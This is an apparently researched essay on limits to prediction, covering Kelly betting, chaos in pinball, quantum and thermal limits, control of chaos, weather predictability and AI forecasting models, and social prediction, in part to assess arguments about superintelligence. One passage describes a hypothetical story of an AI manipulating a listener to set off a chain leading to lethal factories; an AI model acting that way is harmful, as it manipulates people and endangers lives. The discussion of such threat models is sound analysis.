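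Her most important choice may be how much to risk. Suppose she starts with $100 and can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, doubling her stake if she is right and losing it if she is wrong. Betting everything each time gives the highest average result, but she has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets ($0.6^{10}$). The table shows what she would have after 100 bets if she won exactly 60 of them.

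| Share of her money on each bet | Money after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|
| 10% | $450 |
| 20% | $749 |
| 50% | $3.34 |
| 100% | $0 |

Every row has the same advantage and number of wins. She loses almost everything in the third row because betting 50% of her money each time turns $100 into $75 after one win and one loss, and the extra wins don't make up for this. For an even-money bet that wins with probability $p$, money grows fastest in the long run when the share bet each time is $2p - 1$, here 20%. Gamblers and investors call this rule the Kelly criterion.

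A winning player can also go broke at fixed stakes. If she has a bankroll of $B$ big blinds, wins an average of $\mu$ big blinds per 100 hands with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and never changes her stakes or spends her winnings, her chance of eventually going broke is roughly $e^{-2\mu B/\sigma^2}$. With $\mu = 5$ and $\sigma = 100$, that is 37% for a bankroll of 1,000 big blinds and 5% for one of 3,000. Greater skill reduces the risk, but so does starting with more money or playing for smaller stakes. If an opponent can force her to stake everything on a single toss of the 60% coin, she loses those options and has a 40% chance of ruin.

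## Pinball: how chaos defeats prediction

In pinball, nothing is hidden and the ball obeys simple laws, but its motion is chaotic, so even someone who knew those laws perfectly could predict only a short stretch of its path. This limit differs from the one in poker, where even the cleverest player can't see the next card. Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that some abilities have ceilings no intelligence can pass.

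They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power, and ask how well it could predict the future. They chose prediction because they expect a superintelligence to have an unusually large advantage there, compared with tasks that need dexterity. Every forecast starts with some error, because instruments have finite precision, computers round numbers off, outside forces intrude, and heat and quantum effects disturb everything at small scales. Better equipment can shrink this error but can't eliminate it, and in a chaotic system the remaining error soon ruins the forecast.

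Heninger and Johnson then argue that extra intelligence becomes much less useful if a mind can't make better predictions and plan around them. The limit on prediction is standard physics, but the conclusion they draw from it about action is more controversial.

### How an error grows from an atom to a disk

Heninger (2023) analyzes the physics of a simplified pinball game. Three round disks of radius $R$ stand in a triangle, with a gap of $L$ between each pair. The ball moves at constant speed without friction and bounces off the disks perfectly. The player launches it once and wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

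Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance $b$ to one side of the centre. It hits the disk at an angle $\theta$ from head-on, where $b = R\sin\theta$. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance $db$ away. Because the disk is curved, this ball meets the surface at a slightly different angle. The difference $d\theta$ satisfies

$$db = R\cos\theta \, d\theta.$$

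Each ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two outgoing paths differ in direction by $2\,d\theta$. They then travel at least a distance $L$ to the next disk. If $db_0$ is the initial error and $db_1$ is the error at the next disk,

$$db_1 \geq 2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db_0 \geq \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0.$$

The last step holds because $\cos\theta$ is never more than 1. Heninger takes disks with a radius of 2 cm, placed 5 cm apart, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After $N$ bounces it has grown by a factor of at least $5^N$.

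An error the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, grows by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in 12 bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball forecast to hit the middle of a disk could miss it completely. At one metre per second, 12 bounces take about 0.6 seconds.

Computer simulations show the same sensitivity. In *Multi-dimensional chaos I*, Bianchi, Firrotta and colleagues (2025) launched two simulated balls from the same point, in directions that differed by less than one part in ten million, and their paths still diverged. When the researchers zoomed in on the sensitive range of shots, they found smooth stretches mixed with erratic ones at every scale, so aiming more finely doesn't lead to a scale at which all the shots behave alike.

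Heninger adds that a real machine must be even harder to predict than his simplified one. This is plausible among the bumpers, which push the ball away when it hits them. *Chaotic scattering from pinball machine like systems* reports chaos in a model with such bumpers too, although the range of shots that behaved erratically shrank exponentially as the push grew stronger. But a real machine also has ramps and lanes that guide the ball, which can make its path easier to predict.

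### What a longer forecast costs

Physicists measure the growth of errors with the *Lyapunov exponent*, written $\lambda$. If two nearly identical starting states differ by $\delta_0$, the difference after time $t$ is roughly

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}.$$

A positive exponent means that small differences grow. In Heninger's game, counting time in bounces and taking the growth as exactly fivefold, $\lambda = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$ per bounce. Setting the final error equal to the disk's radius gives the number of bounces for which a forecast is useful:

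$$N \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{R}{\delta_0}.$$

| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 1 picometre | 14.7 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above it and adds only about 4.3 bounces. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces, by designing better cameras or building the table more precisely. That prediction would require an initial error of no more than about 50 nanometres. In this game, intelligence improves the forecast mainly by improving the equipment, and the number of predictable bounces grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

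Chaos requires more than a positive exponent. ChaosBook, an online textbook that introduces the subject with the same game, explains that paths must also keep coming back together and mixing. With two disks, nearby paths separate and never meet again. With three, a ball leaving one disk can go to either of the others, so there are $2^n$ possible routes of $n$ bounces. The shots that follow each route form a strip on a graph of starting positions and directions, and every extra bounce splits a strip into two much narrower ones.

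We can use those strips to predict what happens to a large number of balls. If each bounce replaced every strip with two strips exactly a fifth as wide, 40% of the balls would survive each bounce. Out of a million balls, about 10,000 would still be between the disks five bounces later ($0.4^5 \approx 0.01$), although nobody could predict which ones. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable like this, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them. In more complicated systems, the statistics can change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

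### Whether twelve bounces is a quantum limit

Heninger claims that 12 bounces is a limit in principle, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. He appeals to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which states that the uncertainties in an object's position and momentum satisfy

$$\Delta x \, \Delta p \geq \frac{\hbar}{2},$$

where $\hbar$ is about $1.05 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. Momentum is mass times velocity, so for a heavy object the same uncertainty in momentum means a much smaller uncertainty in velocity. If a ball weighs 80 grams and its centre is known to within an atom's width, its velocity need be uncertain by only about $7 \times 10^{-24}$ metres per second. At that speed it would drift less than a hundred-millionth of an atom's width in a day. The principle therefore allows a far more precise launch than Heninger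 assumes.

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, show how to find the real limit. Pinning down the ball's position more tightly makes its sideways velocity less certain, so some intermediate precision gives the smallest error at the next collision. For an object of mass $m$ and speed $v$ that travels a distance $L$ between collisions, they put that smallest error at

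$$\Delta b = 2\sqrt{\frac{\hbar L}{mv}}.$$

According to one calculation, billiard balls can collide only about eight times before quantum uncertainty determines which ball hits which. The calculation assumes that the balls travel a metre between collisions, so the uncertainty grows about 70-fold each time.

In pinball the gaps are shorter and the error grows more slowly. An 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second between disks 5 cm apart has a minimum error of about $1.6 \times 10^{-17}$ metres, about one six-millionth the width of an atom. With Albrecht and Phillips's growth factor of $1 + 2L/R$, which is 6 here, the error reaches 2 cm after about 19 bounces. With Heninger's factor of 5, it takes about 22. The quantum limit is therefore roughly 20 bounces rather than 12. This is an original estimate, not a published result, but it depends only weakly on the assumed weight and speed.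 Making the ball a thousand times heavier would raise the limit by only about two bounces.

Heat is a more immediate obstacle. At room temperature, random thermal motion gives an 80-gram ball a sideways velocity of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ metres per second, enough to shift it by a tenth of an atom's width as it crosses the gap. That would limit the forecast to about 13 bounces, close to Heninger's figure. But a cleverer designer could reduce this error by cooling the ball or measuring its motion, whereas nobody can avoid the error due to the uncertainty principle.

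Correcting the limit changes Heninger's number but not his main point, because a launch six million times more precise lets us predict only nine or ten more bounces. Solving the equations of quantum mechanics wouldn't help either. Heninger explains that the range of places where the ball might be spreads at the rate set by the Lyapunov exponent until it covers the whole table. The equations then give only the probability of finding the ball at each spot.

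### How experts avoid the chaos

Heninger raises the objection that some people are much better at pinball than others, even though nobody can predict the ball for long. Professionals do better by keeping the ball away from the areas where its motion is chaotic. They usually catch it with a flipper, one of the two levers at the bottom of the table, and shoot it up a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers. Heninger guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back and keep the game interesting.

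Beginners tend to hit the ball away whenever it comes near, according to a University of British Columbia presentation on pinball technique (UBC 2018). More skilled players *trap* it by holding up a flipper so that the ball comes to rest against it. Lysator's *Skills for the Intermediate Pinball Player* recommends the trap because a still ball is much easier to aim. If the ball arrives too fast, a player can lower the flipper as it lands. The British champion Craig Pullen explains in a tutorial by Beresford that this move, called a drop catch, takes away the ball's momentum.

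A trap also removes the accumulated error. The ball comes to rest in nearly the same place whether it arrived from the left or the right, so the next shot doesn't depend on the ball's earlier path. A player who makes a hundred shots this way needs a hundred short forecasts, and none has to be more precise than the first.

Skill helps much more in this part of the game. Suppose a player loses the ball whenever she misses the ramp, and each shot is independent. If she hits the ramp 90% of the time, she makes an average of nine successful shots before missing. At 99% the average is 99, and at 99.9% it is 999. Cutting her error rate to a tenth lengthens her run about tenfold, while making a launch between Heninger's disks ten times as precise adds less than one and a half bounces.

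Heninger's own example therefore doesn't support his claim that planning a consistently successful strategy requires being able to predict what will happen. Expert players can't predict the ball's path among the bumpers, but they can choose shots that rarely send it there. AI Impacts similarly suggests that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board.

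### Does the argument prove too much?

Critics of the chaos argument reply that a planner can succeed without predicting what a chaotic system will do. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it makes money reliably because it knows the odds and takes thousands of bets. A planner with many options can also choose one that works however the chaotic system behaves.

Chaos rules out some plans. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI says something that makes a listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories capable of killing everyone. The AI would have to predict every link from the start, without a chance to correct anything. The argument is much weaker against an AI that can watch what happens and change its plan.

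The critics' other main objection is that the argument would also rule out human success. The argument's premises are that chaos is common, that planning requires prediction and that nobody can predict chaotic systems for long. None of these is specific to machines, so if they showed that a superintelligence couldn't achieve much, they would show the same about people. But people have learned to fly and to cure diseases in a world full of chaotic systems.

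Heninger and Johnson could fairly answer that they claim only that some abilities have ceilings, and that they don't consider intelligence useless in a chaotic world. But to show that there is a low ceiling on what a superintelligence could achieve, they would also need to show that people have already found most of the predictable patterns that matter, or that every route to the superintelligence's goal depends on something chaotic. Neither follows from the physics, and continuing scientific progress is evidence against the first. The critics haven't shown how much remains to be found. AI Impacts largely sides with the critics on how much a superintelligence could achieve. It expects chaos to narrow the gap between people and a superintelligence, but doubts that people helped by narrow AI could compete effectively, because people do badly at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

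### Controlling what nobody can predict

Chaos also limits action less than it limits prediction, because an agent can intervene as events unfold. An extreme case is a pendulum balanced upside down on its hinge. It normally falls over, but stays up if a motor shakes the hinge up and down fast enough. Upward acceleration of the hinge tips a leaning pendulum further over, while downward acceleration pulls it back towards the vertical. The pendulum wobbles in time with the shaking and leans slightly more during the downward pulls, so they have the larger effect on average.

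For a small weight on a light rod of length $\ell$, the upright position is stable if

$$A^2\omega^2 > 2g\ell,$$

where $A$ is how far the hinge moves either side of its middle position, $\omega$ is the frequency of the shaking in radians per second and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A 20 cm rod on a hinge that moves 1 cm either way needs about 32 shakes a second. The motor doesn't measure or predict anything. An upright pendulum is unstable rather than chaotic, though, and controlling chaos usually requires some measurement.

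In 1985 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that chaotic motion is uncontrollable as well as unpredictable. *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, by Dubé and Després, recounts that he thought the mathematician John von Neumann was wrong to think small pushes in the right places could stabilize any unstable motion. Dyson expected such pushes to produce only more chaos. But in 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described a way to do much of what von Neumann had in mind.

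Their method relies on the repeating paths that a chaotic system typically contains. Each path is unstable, so the system soon leaves it, but eventually passes close to it again. The controller waits until then and slightly adjusts a setting, such as a voltage, to push the system back towards the path. It repeats the correction whenever the system begins to drift.

*Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) applies the method to a simple formula that produces chaos:

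$$x_{n+1} = \mu x_n(1 - x_n), \qquad \mu = 3.9.$$

The simplest repeating path is a single value, $x^* = 1 - 1/\mu \approx 0.7436$, which the formula turns back into itself. Near this value, each step multiplies the error by about $-1.9$. If $x$ is 0.005 too high, it will be about 0.0096 too low after the next step. To cancel the error, the controller changes $\mu$ for one step by

$$\Delta\mu = \frac{\mu(2x^*-1)}{x^*(1-x^*)}\,(x_n - x^*) \approx 10\,(x_n - x^*).$$

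Here the controller raises $\mu$ by 0.05, a change of just over 1%, which removes most of the error and leaves $x$ only about 0.0002 too low. The controller only has to predict one step ahead, so keeping control for longer doesn't require finer measurements. The sensitivity that ruins long forecasts also helps the controller, because it lets small adjustments have large effects.

The method also works outside computer models. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists successful experiments on a magnetic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and a chemical reaction. But according to *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos*, random noise can occasionally throw a controlled system far from its path. The controller also needs a setting it can change quickly enough.

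In Heninger's game, almost every ball eventually leaves the disks, so a controller can't wait for one to come near the right path. It would have to launch the ball close to a repeating path, such as the straight line between the centres of two disks, and then keep correcting it. Suppose it could measure the ball's path to within a hundredth of a millimetre at each bounce. That precision alone would give a useful forecast of fewer than five bounces. But if the controller also moved the disks slightly at each bounce to compensate, the error would grow to only about a twentieth of a millimetre between corrections, and the ball could in principle keep bouncing indefinitely. Heninger's rules forbid this because the player acts only at the launch. Even where the rules allow it, the controller has to keep making corrections, because if it made none for five bounces in a row, the error would be larger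 than the radius of a disk.

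## Weather: what better models can and cannot buy

Forecasters measure the atmosphere every few hours and start a new forecast, because nobody can steer the weather the way a controller steadies a chaotic machine. How long each forecast stays useful depends on how well they know the current state, how good their model is, and a limit that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described in the 1960s. Weather is a good test of claims about such limits because forecasters have compared their predictions with the actual weather every day for decades.

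### Why the horizon is finite

In 1961 Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printout that gave one value as 0.506, where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other. Two years later he published just three equations that behave the same way.

Lorenz also had a reason to expect small differences to grow in real weather, which never settles into an exact cycle. If they stayed small, weather that came close to an earlier state would develop almost as it had before, and would end up repeating itself. Lorenz (1982) noted that this argument proves the atmosphere is unstable but doesn't establish how soon forecasts must fail.

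If sensitivity to small errors were the only obstacle, forecasters could still look further ahead by measuring more precisely. In Heninger's pinball game, errors of every size grow at the same rate, so each thousandfold improvement in precision adds the same 4.3 bounces. But Lorenz (1969) argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that some fluids become unpredictable after a fixed time, however small the initial error, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. A thunderstorm can change completely within hours, while a weather system a thousand kilometres wide takes days. Removing the errors from all but the finest details therefore extends the forecast only by the short time it takes for errors in those details to spread to larger scales.

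The gains form a series. In the kind of turbulence that Lorenz emphasised, an eddy of width $L$ moves at a speed proportional to $L^{1/3}$, so the time it takes to turn over is proportional to

$$\frac{L}{L^{1/3}} = L^{2/3}.$$

An eddy an eighth as wide turns over in a quarter of the time, because $8^{2/3} = 4$. Suppose that errors in features 1,000 km wide ruin the whole forecast in 12 days, and that errors spread from each size to the next at a pace set by the turnover time. Errors in features 125 km wide then need 3 days to reach the 1,000 km features, errors in features 16 km wide need another 0.75 days before that, and so on:

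$$12 + 3 + \frac{3}{4} + \frac{3}{16} + \dots = \frac{12}{1 - \frac{1}{4}} = 16 \text{ days}.$$

| Width of the largest features with errors | Useful forecast | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 12 days | |
| 125 km | 15 days | 3 days |
| 16 km | 15.75 days | 18 hours |
| 2 km | 15.94 days | 4.5 hours |
| Infinitely small | 16 days | 1.5 hours |

The 12-day starting figure is an illustration, and the pattern doesn't depend on it. Each row above the last also needs about 64 times as many weather stations as the one before, because the stations must be eight times closer together in both directions.

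The result depends on the rule for speed. If an eddy's speed were proportional to its width, eddies of all sizes would take equally long to turn over. Every term in the series would be 12 days, and forecasters could extend the horizon indefinitely. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains that critics mainly object to this part of the 1969 model. Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for turbulence that follows the $L^{1/3}$ rule, even at the scale of ordinary weather systems. In real systems more than a few hundred kilometres wide, speed is closer to being proportional to width.

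More realistic simulations have since supported his conclusion. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how two runs of such simulations diverge when they start almost identically. Tiny differences grow fastest in storm clouds, and within 6–12 hours the two runs have completely different clouds. Waves in the air then carry the differences outwards, and after about two weeks even the largest weather patterns disagree. Selz and Craig use "butterfly effect" only for this spread from small scales to large ones, not for ordinary sensitivity to the starting state.

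### How much headroom is left

Forecasters have gained about one day of useful forecast per decade since around 1980, so today's six-day forecast is about as accurate as the five-day forecast was ten years ago. Satellites, faster computers and better methods of combining observations contributed.

*What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used two modern global models to estimate how much further forecasts can improve. According to Penn State, where Zhang worked, forecasts for the middle latitudes were reliable for 9–10 days, and new technology could add another four or five. At the past rate of progress, that gain would take forty or fifty years. Heninger and Johnson's ten-day horizon for weather is therefore closer to current performance than to the ceiling.

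Five days is the best case, and *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) specifies that it would take a nearly perfect model and a starting error about a tenth of today's. On these figures, even a superintelligence that achieved both still could not forecast the weather on a particular day next month.

The reply was to Žagar and Szunyogh, who had questioned the study's methods. Other estimates are somewhat higher. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites simulations in which errors stop growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. It also cites evidence that averages of many forecasts keep some skill until about day 23. All these figures come from models, because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from slightly different starting states.

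Forecasters haven't yet reached the steeply diminishing returns in the table. Selz and Craig estimate that error growth from the smallest scales will dominate only when starting errors fall to about 10% of their current size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly suggested that errors in large features often limit even local forecasts. For now, better knowledge of the large-scale weather can still extend forecasts by a useful amount of time.

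### AI models in daily forecasting

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations for how air, heat and moisture move, in short time steps. An AI model instead learns from about forty years of reconstructed global weather. It predicts the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one.

Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, mention an estimate that it would take about $10^{30}$ years of records to find a past day that closely matched today's weather over the whole globe. AI models succeeded with forty years of records because they learn how weather develops and don't need a matching day. The estimate was a limit on one method of forecasting, much as titotal's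 results at queen odds were a limit on one chess program.

Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast matched the best physics-based models in 2023. DeepMind's GenCast added probability forecasts in December 2024. Newer models have mostly replaced them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and other outside models when it upgraded its own AI system, AIFS, on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

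AIFS became part of ECMWF's regular service in 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% lower than those of ECMWF's physics model. For rain, this gives half a day to a day of extra warning, close to what a decade of progress used to bring. AIFS also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better, but underestimates the storms' intensity.

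According to ECMWF (2025), the AI system uses about a thousandth as much energy as the physics model and runs more than ten times as fast. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the AI system works on a 31 km grid and the physics model on a finer 9 km one.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced three AI forecasting systems in December 2025. One produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's main physics model needs, according to Carrier Management (2026). Another, which NOAA built by retraining GraphCast, extends useful forecasts by 18–24 hours. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that the third, which combines AI and physics forecasts, consistently beat both in early tests. This suggests that the two kinds of model make partly different errors.

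DeepMind's current model has made the US National Hurricane Center's three-day forecasts as good as its two-day forecasts used to be, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Dan Brown, the center's head of operations, warned that individual models can still "wildly flip" a storm's predicted track from one run to the next, so specialists decide which models to trust.

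Physics models also remain necessary because AIFS starts from their estimate of the current weather. Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF improved the physics system in 2026, the old version of AIFS made temperature errors up to 20% larger because the new estimates differed from those it had learned from. They had to retrain AIFS. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes another system, still being tested, that forecasts directly from observations and was running in real time by November.

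### The missing butterfly effect

AI models forecast well even though they get the growth of tiny errors wrong. Selz and Craig (2023) ran the AI model Pangu-Weather and the German physics model ICON five times each, from starting states that differed by a thousandth of today's usual uncertainty, and measured how quickly the winds diverged.

In ICON, a physics-based model, differences between forecasts from nearly identical starting states grew very rapidly in the first few hours. The energy of these differences grew only 3.1-fold in three days in Pangu-Weather, an AI model, about as slowly as when the starting states differed by the full uncertainty in the initial conditions (2.3-fold). By then the differences in ICON had about 100,000 times as much energy. A model in which small errors always grow this slowly wrongly implies that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

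Three years later Selz and Craig tested six AI models, including GraphCast and GenCast. Some showed no rapid early error growth. In others, the growth came from numerical noise rather than storms, and in some cases it depended on the type of processor running the model. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2026) found that four recent models, including ones that make probability forecasts, also reproduce the early growth poorly.

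Vonich and Hakim interpret this failure differently. They think AI models may have few fast-growing small errors because such errors matter less to large-scale weather than Lorenz believed. Their evidence is a set of forecasts for 2020 that they improved after the fact. They ran GraphCast from a standard estimate of the weather on a given day, compared the result with what happened, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this process, fitting the first two days and then gradually extending the period.

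After this adjustment, the average error at ten days fell by 86% across 732 forecasts, and by at least 77% in each. In a subset of 61 forecasts fitted over 32 days, the predictions stayed useful for 27.5 days. By the usual standard, a forecast is useful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal is at least 0.6.

Vonich and Hakim could choose their starting states only because they knew the following weeks' weather, and they acknowledge that they have no way to find such states in real time. These results therefore don't mean that anyone could have forecast the weather of 2020 a month ahead. Similarly, someone who has watched ten coin tosses can choose the one correct list of calls from all 1,024 possible lists, but nobody could have known beforehand which list was correct.

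Their results indicate how hard that would be. The average adjustment, which a forecaster could apply to any day, reduced errors by only 1–2%, so nearly all the benefit came from details specific to each date. Those details had to be so fine that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, was too coarse for fitting much beyond 14 days. In a separate test, GraphCast's errors doubled about once a day. At that rate, extending a useful forecast from 10 days to 27.5 through better measurement would require starting errors roughly 185,000 ($2^{17.5}$) times smaller.

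Because the adjustments were made in hindsight, they may have corrected the starting state or compensated for GraphCast's flaws. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by 21% at four days, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the correction must therefore be real, but much of it seems to suit only GraphCast. Balloon measurements provide some independent support for the adjustments, which strengthened a tropical wind pattern that seems to be too weak in the standard estimate. Vonich and Hakim also point out that they adjusted only 1.6% as many numbers as they had to match. This is limited reassurance, because weather at neighbouring places and times is so similar that the numbers to match are far from independent.

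Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer an explanation for both the accuracy of AI models and their missing butterfly effect. The training data leaves out small, fast motions. A model can learn their average influence on large-scale weather without simulating them, so it avoids their rapidly growing errors.

They tested this on a simplified atmosphere that Lorenz devised, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained on all the variables reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of models trained only on the slow ones. The researchers saw a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather. The version with 24-hour time steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps amplified small errors much faster and was useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a model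 that takes 24 times as many steps has more chances to introduce errors, and the one-hour version also produced unrealistic small-scale variation.

If this explanation is right, leaving out the butterfly effect helps AI models at today's level of starting error, where the effect matters little, but makes them poor evidence about how far ahead weather can ultimately be forecast. It would also mean that GraphCast could follow the real weather for a month from the right starting state because it lacks the process that makes such a state impossible in physics models. Vonich and Hakim would answer that GraphCast matched the real atmosphere, not just another simulation. To settle the matter, someone would have to show that adjusted starting states also give month-long forecasts in a detailed physics model, or find a way to choose those states without hindsight.

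### Deciding with a probability

A forecast can be useful even when the outcome is uncertain. Forecasting centres run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and turn the results into probabilities. If 15 of 51 forecasts predict frost, the chance of frost is about 30%. ECMWF considers this range of possibilities much more valuable to users than a single forecast, however accurate.

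Suppose a fruit grower can protect her orchard for $2,000 a night, and an unprotected frost costs her $10,000. If the chance of frost is $p$, going without protection costs her $10{,}000p$ on average, so she should protect whenever

$$p > \frac{2{,}000}{10{,}000} = 20\%.$$

The table shows a season of 100 nights. It assumes that protection always works and that the forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that frost comes on 30% of the nights when the forecast gives a 30% chance of it.

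| Forecast chance of frost | Nights | Frosts | Cost of protecting every night | Cost of never protecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| All nights | 100 | 20 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Without a forecast, she knows only that frost comes on 20% of nights, and she loses $200,000 whatever she does. With the probabilities, she protects the orchard on the 40 nights when the chance of frost is 30% or more, and the season costs her $30,000 + $60,000 + $20,000 = $110,000. A forecast that gave only the more likely outcome would predict no frost on nights with a 30% chance of it, so she would leave the orchard unprotected on those nights and lose $140,000 in total.

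On 21 of the nights with a 30% chance of frost, she pays for protection and no frost comes. She is still right to pay, because she can't tell these nights in advance from the nine when frost does come. Knowing the outcome every time would reduce her costs to $40,000, so using the probabilities saves her more than half of what perfect foresight would. Her neighbour, who pays $5,000 a night for protection, should protect only when the same forecast puts the chance of frost above 50%.

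AI models improve these probabilities partly because they need less computation, which makes larger ensembles practical. If a dangerous storm has a 1% chance of forming, about 60% of 51-member ensembles will contain no sign of it ($0.99^{51} \approx 0.60$). DeepMind's hurricane model runs 1,000 scenarios, and about ten of them should include the storm if the model's probabilities are accurate.

Past the predictability horizon, the forecast for the orchard would be a 20% chance of frost every night, and the grower would be back to losing $200,000. Even within the horizon, a better forecast helps her only if it changes what she does. If protection cost $10,000 a night, as much as the damage from a frost, a perfect forecast would save her nothing.

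## Predicting people and world events

It is harder to find out why a forecast about people failed than why a weather forecast did, because nobody has equations for a family, an audience or a government like those for the motion of air. The forecaster may have lacked information, used a poor model or run into irreducible uncertainty. A superintelligence could build better models and perhaps collect more information, but the irreducible uncertainty would remain.

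### Life outcomes, hit songs and online posts

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The teams had thousands of variables about the families, which a long-running study had collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. The organisers, including the sociologist Matthew Salganik, tested the predictions on families whose outcomes they had held back. They reported in 2020 that even the best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple model with a few variables.

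Poor methods are unlikely to be the main reason. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, some teams built their models on theory and earlier research, while others began with as many variables as they could. If a much better method for this data existed, one of the 160 teams would probably have found it. But they all had data on the same few thousand families, which is not many for thousands of variables, so even the best method might have done better with more families.

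The data may also have left out important causes. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the study to find out why their lives were so hard to predict. If, for example, a boy's grades fell because his father died when the boy was 12, no survey at age nine could have recorded the cause, but a longer questionnaire might have picked up an uncle whose help with homework raised the boy's grades.

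In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, language models used essays by people born in Great Britain in 1958 to predict the writers' cognitive ability and education. The predictions were about as accurate as those from genetic data or expert assessments, or better. This suggests that writing can contain predictive information that standard surveys miss. But the study covers only people born in one year, and ability and education are probably more stable than outcomes such as whether a family is evicted in a particular year.

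The Music Lab experiments, which Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, isolated chance more directly by running the same music market several times. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw nothing about other people's choices. The researchers divided the rest among eight "worlds", where each visitor could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The best songs, judging by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. For the songs in between, almost any result was possible, and the same song could be popular in one world and unpopular in another.

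All eight worlds had the same songs and similar audiences, so nobody could have predicted which world would favour which song by knowing more about the songs. In a simple model of how this can happen, two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new visitor chooses between them with probabilities equal to their shares of the downloads so far. After 100 more downloads, every possible split is equally likely, so 90 to 10 is as likely as 50 to 50. The first few choices are luck, but later visitors copy them and the shares settle down. Someone who waits for the first hundred downloads can predict fairly well how the next thousand will split.

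Martin and Hofman (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, studied how far posts spread on Twitter. They had an unprecedented amount of data on users, content and past success, but their best models explained less than half the variance in the size of a *cascade*, the chain of shares that follows a post. To find out whether better data would help, they simulated posts spreading through an artificial network similar to Twitter and found limits on prediction close to those with real data. They expect the limit on accuracy to be even lower in social systems where data is harder to get.

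A calculation shows how much chance can matter here. Suppose each copy of a post leads to an average of $r$ further shares, and the actual number varies at random around that average (following a Poisson distribution). Counting the original post, the final size of the cascade has

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{1-r}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{r}{(1-r)^3}.$$

If $r = 0.9$, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. About 41% of the posts get no shares at all, while a few reach hundreds of people. Even someone who knew $r$ exactly couldn't predict how far a single post would spread. Small errors in measuring $r$ also cause large errors in the predicted mean, which doubles to 20 at $r = 0.95$.

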